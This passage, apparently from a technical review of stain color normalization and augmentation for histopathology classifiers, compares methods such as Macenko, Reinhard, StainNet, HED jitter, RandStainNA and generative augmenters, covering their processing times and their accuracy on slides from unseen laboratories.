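*StainNet* (Kang, Luo and colleagues, 2021) trains a much smaller network to copy StainGAN's output, so unlike the network of Tellez and colleagues, this network never trains on artificial recoloring. StainNet's three layers use 1×1 convolutions, which compute each output pixel from the corresponding input pixel alone. With about 1,000 parameters, it amounts to a smooth color conversion table. It can't draw a nucleus where there was none, but it also recolors two tissues of the same color identically.

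StainNet needs images from the new laboratory to learn the conversion. Kang and colleagues trained both recoloring networks in their tumor-classification experiment partly on patches from the test hospital, so the scores don't measure performance on an unseen laboratory.

A more recent approach normalizes the network's representation of a patch rather than its pixels. *Histopathology Image Normalization via Latent Manifold Compaction* (2026) multiplies the amounts of hematoxylin and eosin in each patch by random factors between 0.5 and 2.0, then trains a network to give all versions of the patch the same representation. The factors change only the amounts of dye, so this training doesn't cover changes in the stain vectors.

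### Choosing the reference

The Reinhard, Macenko and Vahadane methods usually take their target from one reference image, so a poor choice affects every slide. If the reference in the worked example had a hematoxylin percentile of 0.8 instead of 1.6, the example pixel would become a washed-out (182, 106, 192). The classifier can adapt to a uniform shift because its training images shift too. But compressing the nuclei into a narrower range of pixel values loses some of their texture, which the classifier can't recover.

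A usable reference image has well-stained nuclei, clearly pink tissue and no folds, blood or pen marks. It should also come from a training laboratory if the classifier will be tested on an unseen laboratory. Researchers often pick the image by eye, as Kang and colleagues did for the three classical methods. *StainPIDR* (2025) proposes an algorithm to select it from the dataset. A developer can also average the stain vectors and percentiles of many training slides, which makes the result depend less on any one slide.

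### One estimate per patch or per slide

Estimating the source vectors separately for each patch is convenient but fails on patches with almost no nuclei. Suppose the bluest tissue in such a patch has concentrations of 0.2 hematoxylin and 1.0 eosin, and the rest is pure eosin. The bluest pixels have the color (209, 82, 216). Macenko's algorithm treats this pink mixture as pure hematoxylin, computes 1.16 units of it, and scales that amount up to the reference percentile of 1.6.

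| Estimate from | Hematoxylin after rescaling | Eosin after rescaling | Red, green, blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole slide | 0.16 | 1.2 | 184, 72, 181 |
| This patch alone | 1.6 | 0 | 106, 76, 146 |

The patch-level estimate has colored connective tissue the dark purple of nuclei. Neighboring patches with many nuclei would keep their connective tissue pink, so the same tissue would vary in color across the slide.

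Rescaling patch by patch can also remove color differences that help with diagnosis. Tumor nuclei often take up more hematoxylin than normal ones. If the 99th percentile of hematoxylin is 2.0 in a tumor patch and 1.2 in a normal patch, normalization sets both to 1.6. Macenko and colleagues say that stain intensity depends partly on the amount of the biological substance, which is what they want to measure. But a single percentile can't separate that amount from the effects of dye strength and fading. Tellez and colleagues suspect that classical normalization hides useful features in a way like this, but they didn't test it.

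A slide-level estimate preserves differences between patches of the same slide but still evens out differences between slides. Evening out differences between slides may sometimes help by weakening the color shortcut in the Camelyon17-WILDS training set.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compute the stain vectors once per slide, using tissue sampled from up to 20 patches. For the rescaling, they use the median of the patches' 99th percentiles. If tumor covers less than half of the patches, the median comes mostly from normal tissue, and tumor nuclei can stay darker than the reference. Dolezal and colleagues offer a simpler option in their software, which takes the highest stain concentrations from a small overview image of the slide. This generally increased contrast but occasionally washed out detail in pale areas such as fat. They advise against it unless the user can first remove pen marks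 and other artifacts.

### Background, artifacts and altered structure

Jabar, Torkpour and colleagues (2026) compared 11 methods in *A Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Color Normalization Methods in Histopathology*. To test what happens to empty background, they painted parts of each image near-white, normalized the image and measured the color change in those parts. They counted a pixel as visibly changed if its color changed by more than 5 on CIEDE2000, a scale of perceived color difference.

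Macenko's and Vahadane's methods visibly changed at most 0.16% of the background, as expected, because their formula maps bare glass to $I_0$ regardless of the stain vectors. Reinhard's method changed all of the background by an average of 28 units, and StainNet changed all of it by 11, but both left it smooth. StainGAN and two other generative methods also added texture, which is worrying because the areas where they added it contained nothing to recolor.

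The test used an almost perfectly white background. Ramakrishnan and colleagues handle tinted glass by estimating $I_0$ for each channel as the 80th percentile of a sample of pixels brighter than 220, instead of assuming it is 255.

Jabar and colleagues also normalized images containing folds or blur, with and without the artifact painted near-white, and compared the nuclei outside the artifact. The two results differed most for Reinhard's method, histogram matching and a generative method called SAStainDiff, and least for StainNet. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the artifacts, because the added white also changes the image's statistics.

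Evidence is mixed on whether stain normalization alters tissue structure. Kang and colleagues used the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images, to compare normalized images from an Aperio scanner with real images of the same slides from a Hamamatsu scanner. StainGAN came closest to the Hamamatsu images, with 0.706, against 0.656 for Macenko's method and 0.617 for Reinhard's. But it had the lowest similarity to the original Aperio images, 0.912, while the three classical methods scored about 0.965.

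Jabar and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they compared only pixels inside nuclei. StainGAN scored 0.94 and Reinhard's method 0.75. The index also responds to changes in brightness and contrast, so a low score doesn't prove that a nucleus changed shape. The choice of method hardly affected the accuracy of the nucleus detector they trained.

### Processing time

In 2019, Tellez and colleagues timed four methods on a slide image of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels, excluding the time to read and write files. Kang and colleagues later measured how many images per second five methods could process. The right-hand column shows those rates converted to the same slide size, assuming images of 512 by 512 pixels, as in their dataset.

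| Method | Measured by Tellez and colleagues | Calculated from Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table based on detected nuclei | 21.8 min | |
| Tellez and colleagues' network | 26.0 min | |
| Macenko | 111.2 min | 40 min |
| Style-transfer network | 217.8 min | |
| Reinhard | | 3 min |
| Vahadane | | 5.3 hours |
| StainGAN | | 8 min |
| StainNet | | 11 seconds |

The assumption about image size fits Kang and colleagues' own statement that StainNet needs 40 seconds for a slide four times as large.

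These times depend heavily on the software. Ramakrishnan and colleagues normalized 5-gigapixel images, twice the size in the table, in a few minutes with their version of Vahadane's method. They ran the pixel calculations on a graphics card and solved the slow factorization once per slide, on a small sample. Dolezal and colleagues, who did not use such shortcuts, found Vahadane's method too slow to use during training.

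Their software can run Reinhard's and Macenko's methods while a classifier trains, so the developer doesn't have to store a second copy of the images. Reinhard's method ran faster on a graphics card and Macenko's on an ordinary processor. Skipping brightness standardization raised the top speed of Macenko's method by 51% in one programming framework and 24% in another. Skipping it also saves time after training, because every new slide needs normalizing too.

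## Random stain perturbation during training

Stain augmentation methods differ mainly in where their range of colors comes from. A developer can choose this range by eye, measure it in the training set, or have a network learn it from slides from many laboratories.

### HED jitter

Tellez, Balkenhol and colleagues (2018) introduced HED jitter in *Whole-Slide Mitosis Detection in H&E Breast Histology Using PHH3 as a Reference*, where they trained a detector of dividing cells. The letters stand for hematoxylin, eosin and DAB, the three dyes in the fixed matrix. With $s$ for the strength, the program does the following to each patch:

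1. Convert the pixels to optical density, replacing zeros with a small positive value first because zero has no logarithm.
2. Multiply by the inverse of the fixed matrix $M$, whose columns are the hematoxylin, eosin and DAB vectors. This gives three amounts per pixel. On an H&E slide the third is a remainder.
3. For each of the three channels, draw a factor $\alpha$ from $[1-s,\,1+s]$ and a shift $\beta$ from $[-s,\,s]$, with all values equally likely. The same six numbers apply to the whole patch.
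4. Multiply each amount by its factor and add its shift.
5. Multiply by $M$, convert back to red, green and blue, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 255.

In one line, the new optical density is

$$\mathrm{OD}' = M\big(\alpha \odot M^{-1}\,\mathrm{OD} + \beta\big)$$

The table applies single changes to the example pixel, with concentrations of 1.0 hematoxylin and 0.5 eosin, and to bare glass.

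| Change | Example pixel | Bare glass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 129, 77, 181 | 255, 255, 255 |
| Hematoxylin × 1.05 | 124, 75, 178 | 255, 255, 255 |
| Hematoxylin × 1.2 | 113, 67, 170 | 255, 255, 255 |
| Hematoxylin + 0.2 | 113, 67, 170 | 224, 222, 241 |
| Third channel + 0.2 | 122, 69, 155 | 242, 228, 218 |

Multiplying by 1.2 and adding 0.2 have the same effect on this pixel because it contains exactly 1.0 of hematoxylin. They differ on bare glass, where adding 0.2 introduces dye that wasn't there. This is physically odd, but it lets HED jitter simulate a tinted background, which the six-parameter stain family can't do.

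The shifts can imitate any change of white balance if their range is wide enough and no values are clipped. For example, a scanner that records 10% less blue light adds 0.105 to the blue optical density of every pixel, and shifts of about −0.06, −0.05 and +0.17 in the three channels have the same effect.

HED jitter is much less effective at imitating a change in the stain vectors. In the earlier example, the slide's true vectors are 39.4° apart, but its estimated vectors are only 18.9° apart because the tissue contains no pure dye. Factors between 0.8 and 1.2 change the estimated angle only to between 17° and 19.5°, whereas the standard deviation of that angle across the PLISM stainings was 3.7°. The shifts can change the estimate further, but they add the same density to every pixel, which a different dye doesn't do.

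Gao and colleagues give a theoretical reason why randomizing stain color should help. Suppose the training hospital with the most advanced cancers also has the bluest slides. Data from only three hospitals are not enough to determine whether a classifier should rely on the blue or on the features of advanced cancer. In their linear model, the extra error at new hospitals is at least proportional to $1 - D/p$, where $D$ is the number of training hospitals and $p$ is the number of features that vary between hospitals. This holds whenever $D$ is smaller than $p$, however many patches each hospital supplies. Randomizing the color reduces $p$ by removing the color features, while keeping the features of the disease.

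Their guarantee of low error requires dozens of hospitals even when only two useful features remain, so it doesn't apply to a dataset with three hospitals. Stain jitter still reached 90.5% accuracy on the unseen hospital of Camelyon17-WILDS, compared with 75.3% for the best method they tried that wasn't specific to stains.

### The light and strong settings

Tellez and colleagues used $s = 0.05$ in their 2018 experiments, which later became the "light" setting. They chose it to give as much visual variety as possible while the patches still looked realistic. They added a "strong" setting with $s = 0.2$ for their 2019 comparison, and again tuned the ranges by looking at the results. Neither value is based on measured differences between laboratories.

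Both settings in the 2019 comparison, including the light one, also multiply the brightness by a random factor between 0.65 and 1.35 and change the contrast by up to half. A brightness factor of 0.65 turns the example pixel into (84, 50, 118), a far larger change than 5% more hematoxylin. A developer who copies only the value of $s$ will get much less variation than the original classifiers had.

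The shifts, like other optical-density values, need rescaling in a program that uses base-10 logarithms. Without rescaling, a hematoxylin shift of 0.2 turns bare glass into (189, 185, 223) instead of (224, 222, 241). The factors don't need rescaling because they have the same effect in either base.

In 2018, Tellez and colleagues showed that even a small stain jitter during training can substantially affect how well a network detects dividing cells. They trained on slides stained and scanned by one laboratory, and normalized them first so that the network couldn't learn to handle stain variation from the originals. They tested on tissue regions from two other centers and scored the detector by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of dividing cells found.

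| Augmentation during training | F1 |
|---|---|
| Rotation, scaling, elastic deformation, blur | 0.018 |
| The same plus HED jitter at $s = 0.05$ | 0.412 |
| The same plus brightness, contrast, color intensity and noise | 0.613 |

Each row shows the result for a single network at the threshold that worked best on the test images, so the exact values are uncertain. But the increase from 0.018 to 0.412 is too large to be explained by the choice of threshold.

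### Hue and saturation shifts

General image software usually changes colors through hue, saturation and value (HSV). Hue is the position on a color circle, saturation the distance from gray, and value the brightness. Tellez and colleagues tested two settings for hue and saturation, a light one of ±0.1 and a strong one of ±1.

If 0.1 means a tenth of the color circle, the light setting can rotate the hue by up to 36° either way. At that limit, the purple example pixel becomes magenta (181, 77, 171) or blue (77, 87, 181). The strong setting can produce any hue, so nuclei can turn green, and it can also remove the color altogether. "Light" and "strong" therefore mean very different things in the two color spaces.

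A hue shift can approximate a scanner that renders all tissue redder or bluer. But it rotates the hues of nuclei and connective tissue by the same angle, so it can't imitate a slide with more eosin and unchanged hematoxylin. It also doesn't change the color of neutral glass. Still, the 2019 comparison found no substantial difference in accuracy between classifiers trained with HSV and HED changes, which suggests that a classifier can benefit from colors that no dye would produce.

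### Random targets for normalization

A developer can set the range by measuring how much the training images vary instead of choosing it by eye. *RandStainNA* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2022) does this, and turns Reinhard normalization into an augmentation by giving it a new random target each time.

1. Convert the training images to the LAB color space, and compute the mean and standard deviation of each channel in each image. This gives six numbers per image.
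2. For each of the six numbers, compute the average and the spread across the training set, and fit a normal distribution.
3. During training, draw six new numbers from these distributions. They describe the colors of an imaginary reference image.
4. Recolor the patch with Reinhard's formula so that its means and standard deviations match the imaginary reference.

The full version also picks one of three color spaces (LAB, HSV or HED) at random before each recoloring.

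The statistics can be estimated from a small number of images. In a test on colorectal tissue, accuracy was 93.4% when they were estimated from 10 images per tissue class, and 94.0% when they were estimated from the whole training set. The normal distribution did slightly better than a uniform one, which reached 93.0%.

In the same test, ResNet-18, a small standard network, reached 94.7% with RandStainNA, 92.5% with light HED jitter and 88.8% with strong HED jitter, averaged over three runs. Ordinary normalization to a fixed target reached 93.9%, so most of the advantage over jitter may come from the normalizing formula rather than the random targets.

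The measured range has two weaknesses. First, it includes differences in tissue as well as stain, because the means and standard deviations depend on both. The range measured from a single laboratory will therefore be fairly wide even if the laboratory's staining never changes. Second, the program draws the six numbers independently. If dark slides in the training set are always highly saturated, it will still produce dark, pale-colored ones. The program can change the overall tint, brightness and contrast, and can tint the background, but it will rarely produce colors far beyond those of the training laboratories.

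In *Domain Adaptive Cascade R-CNN for MItosis DOmain Generalization (MIDOG) Challenge*, Long, Cheng and colleagues (2021) also randomize the normalization method, applying Reinhard's and Vahadane's methods with set probabilities. Reinhard's method changes the overall tint, while Vahadane's introduces new stain vectors, a change that HED jitter mostly misses. The researchers draw the target means, variances and stain-matrix entries from the ranges found in the training set, then widen those ranges gradually until detection gets worse. Their detector reached an F1 of 0.75 on the challenge's preliminary test set, but they report no version without the random targets, so it is unclear how much the targets contributed.

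Dolezal and colleagues' Slideflow software keeps the usual normalization reference and randomly draws target values around it with a preset standard deviation. The classifier therefore trains on colors centered on the reference, so slides from a new laboratory should go through the same normalization before classification. RandStainNA and HED jitter don't require this step.

A program can also adjust the range while the classifier trains. *Automatic Data Augmentation Learning using Bilevel Optimization for Histopathological Images* (2023) alternately updates the classifier and a second network that chooses the color and shape changes. On six datasets, the results were comparable to or better than those with changes set by hand. The learned changes started strong and became finer during training. They may suit the available images, but if those all come from the same few laboratories, the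 procedure does not favor changes that would help with images from a different one.

### Recoloring learned from several laboratories

Networks that recolor images can learn whole appearances instead of a few statistics. *Structure-Preserving Multi-Domain Stain Color Augmentation using Style-Transfer with Disentangled Representations* (Wagner, Khalili and colleagues, 2021) describes one such network, HistAuGAN. It encodes the tissue structure and the appearance of a patch separately, and a generator combines the two into an image. Like StainGAN, HistAuGAN trains with losses that reward realistic output and recovery of the original image.

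To augment a patch, the program keeps its encoded structure, picks one of the laboratories in the generator's training set, and draws eight random numbers that set the appearance within that laboratory's range. It can also blend the appearances of two laboratories. Because the network is trained on real slides, it can in principle imitate scanner color processing, compression and blur as well as the stain.

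Wagner and colleagues tested HistAuGAN on the CAMELYON17 slides, training each tumor classifier on one center and testing it on the other four. Classifiers trained with HistAuGAN scored better on all the outside centers than those trained with HSV changes or plain flips and rotations. Their results also varied less across those centers. The area under the precision-recall curve, a measure suited to datasets with few tumor patches, had a standard deviation of 0.08 with HistAuGAN, 0.14 with HSV changes and 0.22 with flips and rotations.

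But the generator they released was trained on all five centers. If they used the same one in this experiment, which seems likely, the classifier trained on patches recolored with the test centers' colors. The result would then apply when the developer has unlabeled slides from the new laboratory, not when the laboratory is unseen.

Li, Hu and colleagues avoid this in *A Laplacian Pyramid Based Generative H&E Stain Augmentation Network*. They trained their generator, G-SAN, on 573 slides from about 200 laboratories and 33 tissue sites in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public US collection. G-SAN learns a single range of appearances for all the slides, so it doesn't require labels showing which laboratory each slide came from.

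A Laplacian pyramid splits an image into a small blurred copy and several layers of progressively finer detail, which together add up to the original. Most of the stain color is in the small copy, so G-SAN applies its large network there and processes the detail only lightly. This helps preserve the nuclei and saves time. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels, G-SAN took 6 milliseconds on a computer with a graphics card, compared with 14 for HED jitter and 73 for HistAuGAN.

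On CAMELYON17, again training on one center at a time, G-SAN raised the average F1 by 15.7% over no stain augmentation. This is probably a relative gain, since the 7.3% gain reported for outlining nuclei is an increase from 0.455 to 0.489. G-SAN beat HED jitter, RandStainNA and HistAuGAN. HERandAugment, a histology version of a general method that applies random image changes, came second. It produces unrealistic colors by design. Li and colleagues conclude from G-SAN's win that using colors outside the natural range may not be the best strategy. But HERandAugment did better than several methods that aim for realism, which is some evidence against this.

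### Telling whether the range is too narrow or too wide

The most direct way to check whether a jitter range is narrow is to compare it with measured stain statistics. For a slide with a hematoxylin intensity of 1.85, in the middle of PLISM's typical values, light jitter with factor and shift combined can move the intensity to between 1.71 and 1.99, and strong jitter to between 1.28 and 2.42. PLISM's standard deviation across scanners was 0.56, so even strong jitter covers only about one standard deviation on either side. The clinical slides in SurGen ranged from 0.57 to 3.10. The comparison is rough because those measurements used stain vectors estimated from each slide, but it suggests that light jitter is narrow unless combined with brightness changes.

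Tellez and colleagues plotted the mean and standard deviation of hue and saturation for each dataset and checked whether the recolored training patches spread over the outside datasets. Overlap is encouraging, but two slides can have the same average hue even when one has bluer nuclei and pinker connective tissue. Measuring the two dyes separately would show this difference.

A range is too wide when it erases differences that the classifier needs. *Machine Learning Methods for Histopathological Image Analysis* warns that excessive color changes can cause the final classifier to lose color information. In the earlier example, the tumor and normal patches had 99th percentiles of hematoxylin of 2.0 and 1.2. Light jitter moves these to 1.85–2.15 and 1.09–1.31, so the tumor patch is always darker. Strong jitter moves them to 1.40–2.60 and 0.76–1.64. Because these ranges overlap, darkness alone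 no longer reliably indicates tumor, though the classifier can still compare nuclei with the tissue around them. Whether this is a loss depends on the new laboratory, where a darker stain might have made darkness misleading anyway.

Accuracy on held-out slides from the home laboratory can reveal this kind of damage, and a clear drop would be a reason to narrow the range. In the 2019 comparison, stain augmentation lowered the average score on the home test sets by less than 1%. Testing on home slides can't detect a range that is too narrow, because a classifier trained without stain augmentation can also do very well on them.

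A pathologist's check is most useful for generated images, because a generator can move a cell border and HED jitter can't. Jahanifar and colleagues caution that generator networks may create misleading training data. Wagner and colleagues asked a pathologist to compare 40 patches with their HistAuGAN versions.

| Tissue | Hard to tell apart | Changed, but not the diagnosis | Unusable for diagnosis |
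|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph node | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Breast | 14 | 4 | 2 |

Five unusable patches in 40 is a lot for a method meant to preserve structure, because each unusable patch keeps its original label during training. For HED jitter and HSV changes, a pathologist can judge only whether the colors look plausible, and the HERandAugment results suggest that implausible colors aren't necessarily harmful.

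### The containment condition

Tellez and colleagues write their requirement that the augmented colors include both the training and the test colors as a formula. With $\phi$ for the colors of a set of images,

$$\phi_{\text{augment}} \supseteq \phi_{\text{train}} \quad\text{and}\quad \phi_{\text{augment}} \supseteq \phi_{\text{test}}$$

The first part is easy to meet because a factor of 1 and a shift of 0 return the original patch. The second part refers to slides the developer doesn't have.

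Suppose the laboratories were random draws from one large population. A new laboratory would then fall outside the range of $n$ training laboratories on any single measure, such as hematoxylin intensity, with probability $2/(n+1)$, since each of the $n+1$ laboratories is equally likely to have the lowest or the highest value. That probability is 50% for three training hospitals and about 1% for 200 laboratories. The chance of falling outside on at least one measure is higher when there are several. Jitter extends the range beyond the training hospitals, but checking whether it does so far enough requires slides from the new laboratory. Real test hospitals also aren't always random draws, and Koh and colleagues chose hospital 2 because it looked different.

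A developer can simulate an unseen laboratory by holding out one training laboratory and checking whether the recolored images from the others cover its colors. With three training laboratories, the developer can run this check only three times. Once slides arrive from the new laboratory, the program can measure their colors without labels and flag any slides outside the augmented range. If the developer then widens the range and retrains, slides from that laboratory can no longer fairly test how the method works on an unseen laboratory.

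The condition also seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient for good accuracy. In the 2018 experiments, a jitter of only 5% made a large difference on slides from other centers, although it probably didn't reproduce all of their colors. HistAuGAN did poorly in the tests by Li and colleagues, even though they used the generator that had already learned the colors of all five centers. They suspect this was because they applied it at half the magnification of its training images.

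## Choosing between normalization and augmentation: results from unseen laboratories

Developers can't check a jitter range against an unseen laboratory, so they have to choose between normalization and augmentation based on experiments in which the test slides came from laboratories not used in training.

### The 2019 comparison

Tellez and colleagues trained 760 small networks on four tasks: finding dividing cells in breast tissue, finding metastases in lymph nodes, finding epithelium in prostate tissue, and distinguishing nine tissue types in colorectal cancer. All training and validation slides came from Radboud. Each network had nine convolutional layers and started from random weights.

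They combined five normalization options with seven augmentation settings and added grayscale images with three of those settings, for a total of 38 combinations. They ran each combination on four tasks with five random starts, then measured the AUC on nine further sets of images. Eight came from other laboratories. The ninth was prostate tissue that Radboud had stained and scanned under different conditions, so it doesn't count as an unseen laboratory.

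Light HED jitter without normalization had the best average rank, 1.2 out of 38. Grayscale images with brightness and contrast changes had an average rank of 12.2, and Macenko normalization with only flips and rotations had an average rank of 32.8.

Light jitter has a position of 1.2, although it had the highest AUC on only two of the nine sets and its nine ranks average 6.4. Tellez and colleagues apparently ranked the combinations separately in each of the five repetitions, by their average rank across the sets, and then averaged the five positions. A combination that finished first four times and second once would average 1.2.

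Positions also don't show how large the differences are. The table gives the mean AUC over the nine sets, calculated from the published scores, with the average position in brackets.

| Normalization | Flips and rotations only | Light HED jitter | Strong HED jitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.672 (37.6) | 0.949 (1.2) | 0.944 (8.1) |
| Macenko | 0.867 (32.8) | 0.915 (25.4) | 0.926 (14.4) |
| Lookup table | 0.867 (34.6) | 0.933 (17.9) | 0.941 (14.0) |
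| Style-transfer network | 0.733 (33.6) | 0.947 (2.8) | 0.945 (9.9) |
| Tellez and colleagues' network | 0.918 (23.6) | 0.946 (4.1) | 0.944 (7.9) |

In the left-hand column, every normalization method scores higher than no normalization, most by a wide margin, but jitter alone scores higher than any of them. With jitter, the two network-based normalizers barely change the score, and the two classical ones lower it.

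The jitter columns also include changes to shape, blur, brightness and contrast, so HED jitter alone doesn't explain their advantage over the left-hand column. But without normalization, those other changes alone gave a mean AUC of only 0.716, so the jitter accounted for most of the advantage.

Tellez and colleagues advise strong color augmentation without normalization and light augmentation with it. Their results support this for hue and saturation changes, where the strong setting had an average rank of 4.7 without normalization and the light one 17.4 (lower is better). For HED jitter, the light setting ranked better than the strong one. Macenko's normalization method is also an exception, because it did better with strong jitter than with light.

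They also point out that no combination with a classical normalizer ranked above grayscale. This result depends heavily on one set, the restained Radboud prostate slides, where Macenko's method with strong jitter scored 0.827 and jitter alone scored 0.945. Leaving out that set shrinks the gap in mean AUC between the two from 0.018 to 0.005. On five of the nine sets, adding Macenko's method to strong jitter gave a slightly higher AUC, by at most 0.010.

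A network scored 0.939 on grayscale images of those prostate slides, so it could recognize the tissue without color. Macenko's method probably distorted the images, perhaps through a bad estimate of the stain vectors. A developer who adds it to jitter can therefore expect little benefit on most slides and occasionally a large loss.

### A reversed classifier at Utrecht

The lymph-node slides from Utrecht show most clearly what color augmentation prevents. The first four rows of this table are cumulative.

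| Training images | AUC at Utrecht | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Flips and rotations | 0.406 | 0.375 |
| Plus scaling, deformation, noise and blur | 0.214 | 0.174 |
| Plus brightness and contrast | 0.177 | 0.047 |
| Plus light HED jitter | 0.968 | 0.004 |
| Grayscale, flips and rotations | 0.938 | 0.019 |

An AUC of 0.177 is much worse than guessing. The network gave the normal patch a higher tumor score than the tumor patch in about 82% of tumor-normal pairs, and all five runs were similar. It had learned something that separates the two classes at Utrecht, but in the wrong direction.

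Color is the likely cause, since grayscale images augmented only with flips and rotations reached 0.938. Perhaps tumor patches were darker or bluer than normal ones in the Radboud training slides, while the Utrecht stain and scanner made normal tissue look more like Radboud's tumor. With only four training slides, such a coincidence could easily arise.

Performance dropped less at hospitals whose slides Radboud had scanned. With flips and rotations only, the AUC was 0.811 for Canisius-Wilhelmina and 0.790 for Rijnstate, compared with 0.563 for LabPON and 0.406 for Utrecht, both of which used other scanners. Four hospitals are too few to separate the effect of the scanner from that of the staining, but the pattern is consistent with scanner color mattering a lot. Light HED jitter raised all four AUCs to between 0.946 and 0.976.

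### Stain jitter on Camelyon17-WILDS

Gao and colleagues tested stain jitter on the benchmark version of these slides, with three training hospitals instead of one. They trained a DenseNet-121, a standard image network, starting from random weights. They used hospital 1 to choose settings and decide when to stop training, which leaves hospital 2 as an unseen laboratory. Each result is an average over 20 runs.

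| Training method | Accuracy, same hospitals | Accuracy, hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 89.3% | 65.2% |
| CutMix: paste part of one patch into another | 84.7% | 60.9% |
| DeepCORAL: match feature statistics between hospitals | 92.3% | 62.3% |
| LISA: mix same-class patches from different hospitals | 91.0% | 73.6% |
| RandAugment: general-purpose random image changes | 94.9% | 75.3% |
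| HED jitter | 96.7% | 90.5% |

Jitter removed almost three quarters of the errors on hospital 2. It also reduced the standard deviation between runs from roughly 12 points without augmentation to roughly 4 (standard errors of 2.6 and 0.9 points).

Gao and colleagues searched jitter strengths between 0.05 and 0.1, so they got their result with at most half the jitter strength of the strong setting. Their procedure also has no separate brightness or contrast step, so the result is cleaner evidence for HED jitter than the 2019 comparison.

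The baselines did not include stain normalization. The 15-point lead over RandAugment shows that using knowledge of stains helps a lot, but Macenko's and Reinhard's normalization methods use such knowledge too. On this benchmark, the result therefore supports using jitter but does not show whether it beats normalization.

The benefit was much smaller for a network with extensive prior training. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a large network pretrained on images and captions, stain jitter raised accuracy on hospital 2 from 96.0% without augmentation to 97.1%. The jitter still removed just over a quarter of the errors.

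### Why removing only the misleading differences helps

The linear model of Gao and colleagues describes each hospital by $p$ numbers. Some, such as cancer stage, help predict the label, while others, such as stain color, are misleading because they correlate with the label only by chance in a small sample of hospitals.

A patch gives only a noisy measurement of its hospital's numbers. This makes the misleading numbers useful to the model, because a second clue to the same thing helps average out the noise.

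Suppose a model is trained on patches from two hospitals that differ in three attributes: cancer stage, blueness and image sharpness. The model has to predict a score that depends only on stage. All three attributes are +1 at one hospital and −1 at the other, and each patch shows them with a noise variance of 0.1. A new hospital then sends patches with advanced cancers (+1) on pink (−1), blurred (−1) slides, for which the correct score is +1.

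| Randomized during training | Weight on stage | Weight on blueness | Weight on sharpness | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | −0.32 |
| Blueness | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Blueness and sharpness | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |

Without augmentation, the model gets even the sign wrong, much like the classifiers at Utrecht. Randomizing color removes color as a clue, but the model then relies more on sharpness. Color jitter alone is enough only if color was the main misleading difference.

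Theorem 1 is the full form of the lower limit mentioned earlier, for a model trained without augmentation. Let $D$ be the number of training hospitals, $\tau^2$ the variance of each attribute between hospitals, and $\gamma^2$ the ratio of $\tau^2$ to the noise variance within a hospital. Let $\beta$ hold the true weights of the useful attributes. If $D < p$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(\hat\theta) - R(\theta^*)\big] \;\ge\; \frac{\tau^2\gamma^2\lVert\beta\rVert^2}{1+\gamma^2}\left(1-\frac{D}{p}\right)$$

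Here $R(\hat\theta)$ is the trained model's squared error on data from the whole population of hospitals, and $R(\theta^*)$ is the error of the best possible linear model. The expectation is over random draws of the training hospitals.

The factor $1 - D/p$ is the average share of $\lVert\beta\rVert^2$ that the fitted model misses. Each hospital is one point in a $p$-dimensional space, so $D$ hospitals can vary along at most $D$ directions. The fitted model gives no weight to hospital differences along the other $p - D$ directions, even where the true weights aren't zero. With three hospitals and ten attributes, the factor is 0.7.

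Randomizing everything that differs between hospitals doesn't solve the problem either. By Theorem 4, the extra error is then the whole expression in front of the bracket, no matter how many hospitals the developer has. The augmentation must therefore keep the useful differences. In simulations with five useful and 500 misleading attributes, randomizing only the misleading ones greatly reduced the error, even with fewer hospitals than the formal guarantee requires.

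The proof of Theorem 1 relies on several assumptions:

- The model is ordinary least squares and predicts a continuous value.
- Each training hospital supplies unlimited data.
- The attributes follow normal distributions with equal variance, and the developer draws the training hospitals at random from the same population as the new ones.
- Useful and misleading attributes are separate inputs, and a hospital's misleading attributes are independent of its useful ones.

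None of these describes a neural network that takes pixels as input. In an image, hematoxylin is what makes a nucleus visible, so there is no separate color input to randomize. The theorem also concerns an average over hospitals, whereas Koh and colleagues picked hospital 2 because it looked unusual. By itself, the theorem covers only training without augmentation, so it doesn't prove that HED jitter works on slides or that it beats normalization.

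### Oral cancer: jitter against three normalizers

*Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* (Hua and Zhou, 2026) compared jitter with all three classical normalization methods, using 1,224 public images of oral cancer and normal tissue from 230 patients at two Indian institutions.

They divided the images into five groups, each imitating a different center. They left one group's colors unchanged and recolored the others to be pale, dark, rich in eosin or rich in hematoxylin. To make the hematoxylin-rich group, they multiplied hematoxylin by 1.28 and eosin by 0.90 and made small shifts. They then trained a ResNet-18, pretrained on ordinary photographs, on four groups and tested it on the fifth, with three random starts for each held-out group.

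| Method | AUC over 15 runs, in percent |
|---|---|
| HED jitter at 0.05 | 89.4 ± 2.4 |
| HED jitter at 0.20 | 89.4 ± 2.5 |
| Reinhard | 88.3 ± 3.3 |
| Macenko | 86.5 ± 4.2 |
| Vahadane | 82.7 ± 3.7 |

The spread of results for jitter overlaps with the spreads for Reinhard's and Macenko's methods. But some of the five centers are harder for every method, which widens the spreads, so comparing the methods center by center is more informative. Jitter beat Macenko's method at all five centers, by between 1.1 and 6.0 points. Reinhard's method trailed jitter by 1.1 points, which is too small a difference to mean much.

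The setup favors jitter because Hua and Zhou created the simulated centers with the same HED formula that jitter uses, scaling and shifting the dyes and changing the brightness. Jitter at 0.05 is too weak to reach the held-out center's colors by itself, but the network also trained on four differently recolored groups. The simulation also does not vary the stain vectors independently, which is the difference that Macenko's and Vahadane's methods are best suited to correct.

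The performance of Macenko's method dropped most at the eosin-rich and hematoxylin-rich centers. This is surprising because the method rescales the two dyes separately, so it should easily correct a changed balance between them.

Hua and Zhou blame the loss of useful color. They trained a simple classifier on 37 color statistics, with no information about shape, and it reached an AUC of 72.5% on held-out centers. This shows that color predicts the label, but they would have to repeat the test on normalized images to find out how much of that information normalization removes.

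The 72.5% may also be too high. The public archive doesn't identify patients, so images of one patient can appear in several simulated centers. A classifier could then partly recognize the patient's slide by its color. The archive also contained 14 images that appeared under both labels. After removing these and keeping near-duplicates together, Hua and Zhou obtained 90.9% with jitter instead of 89.4%.

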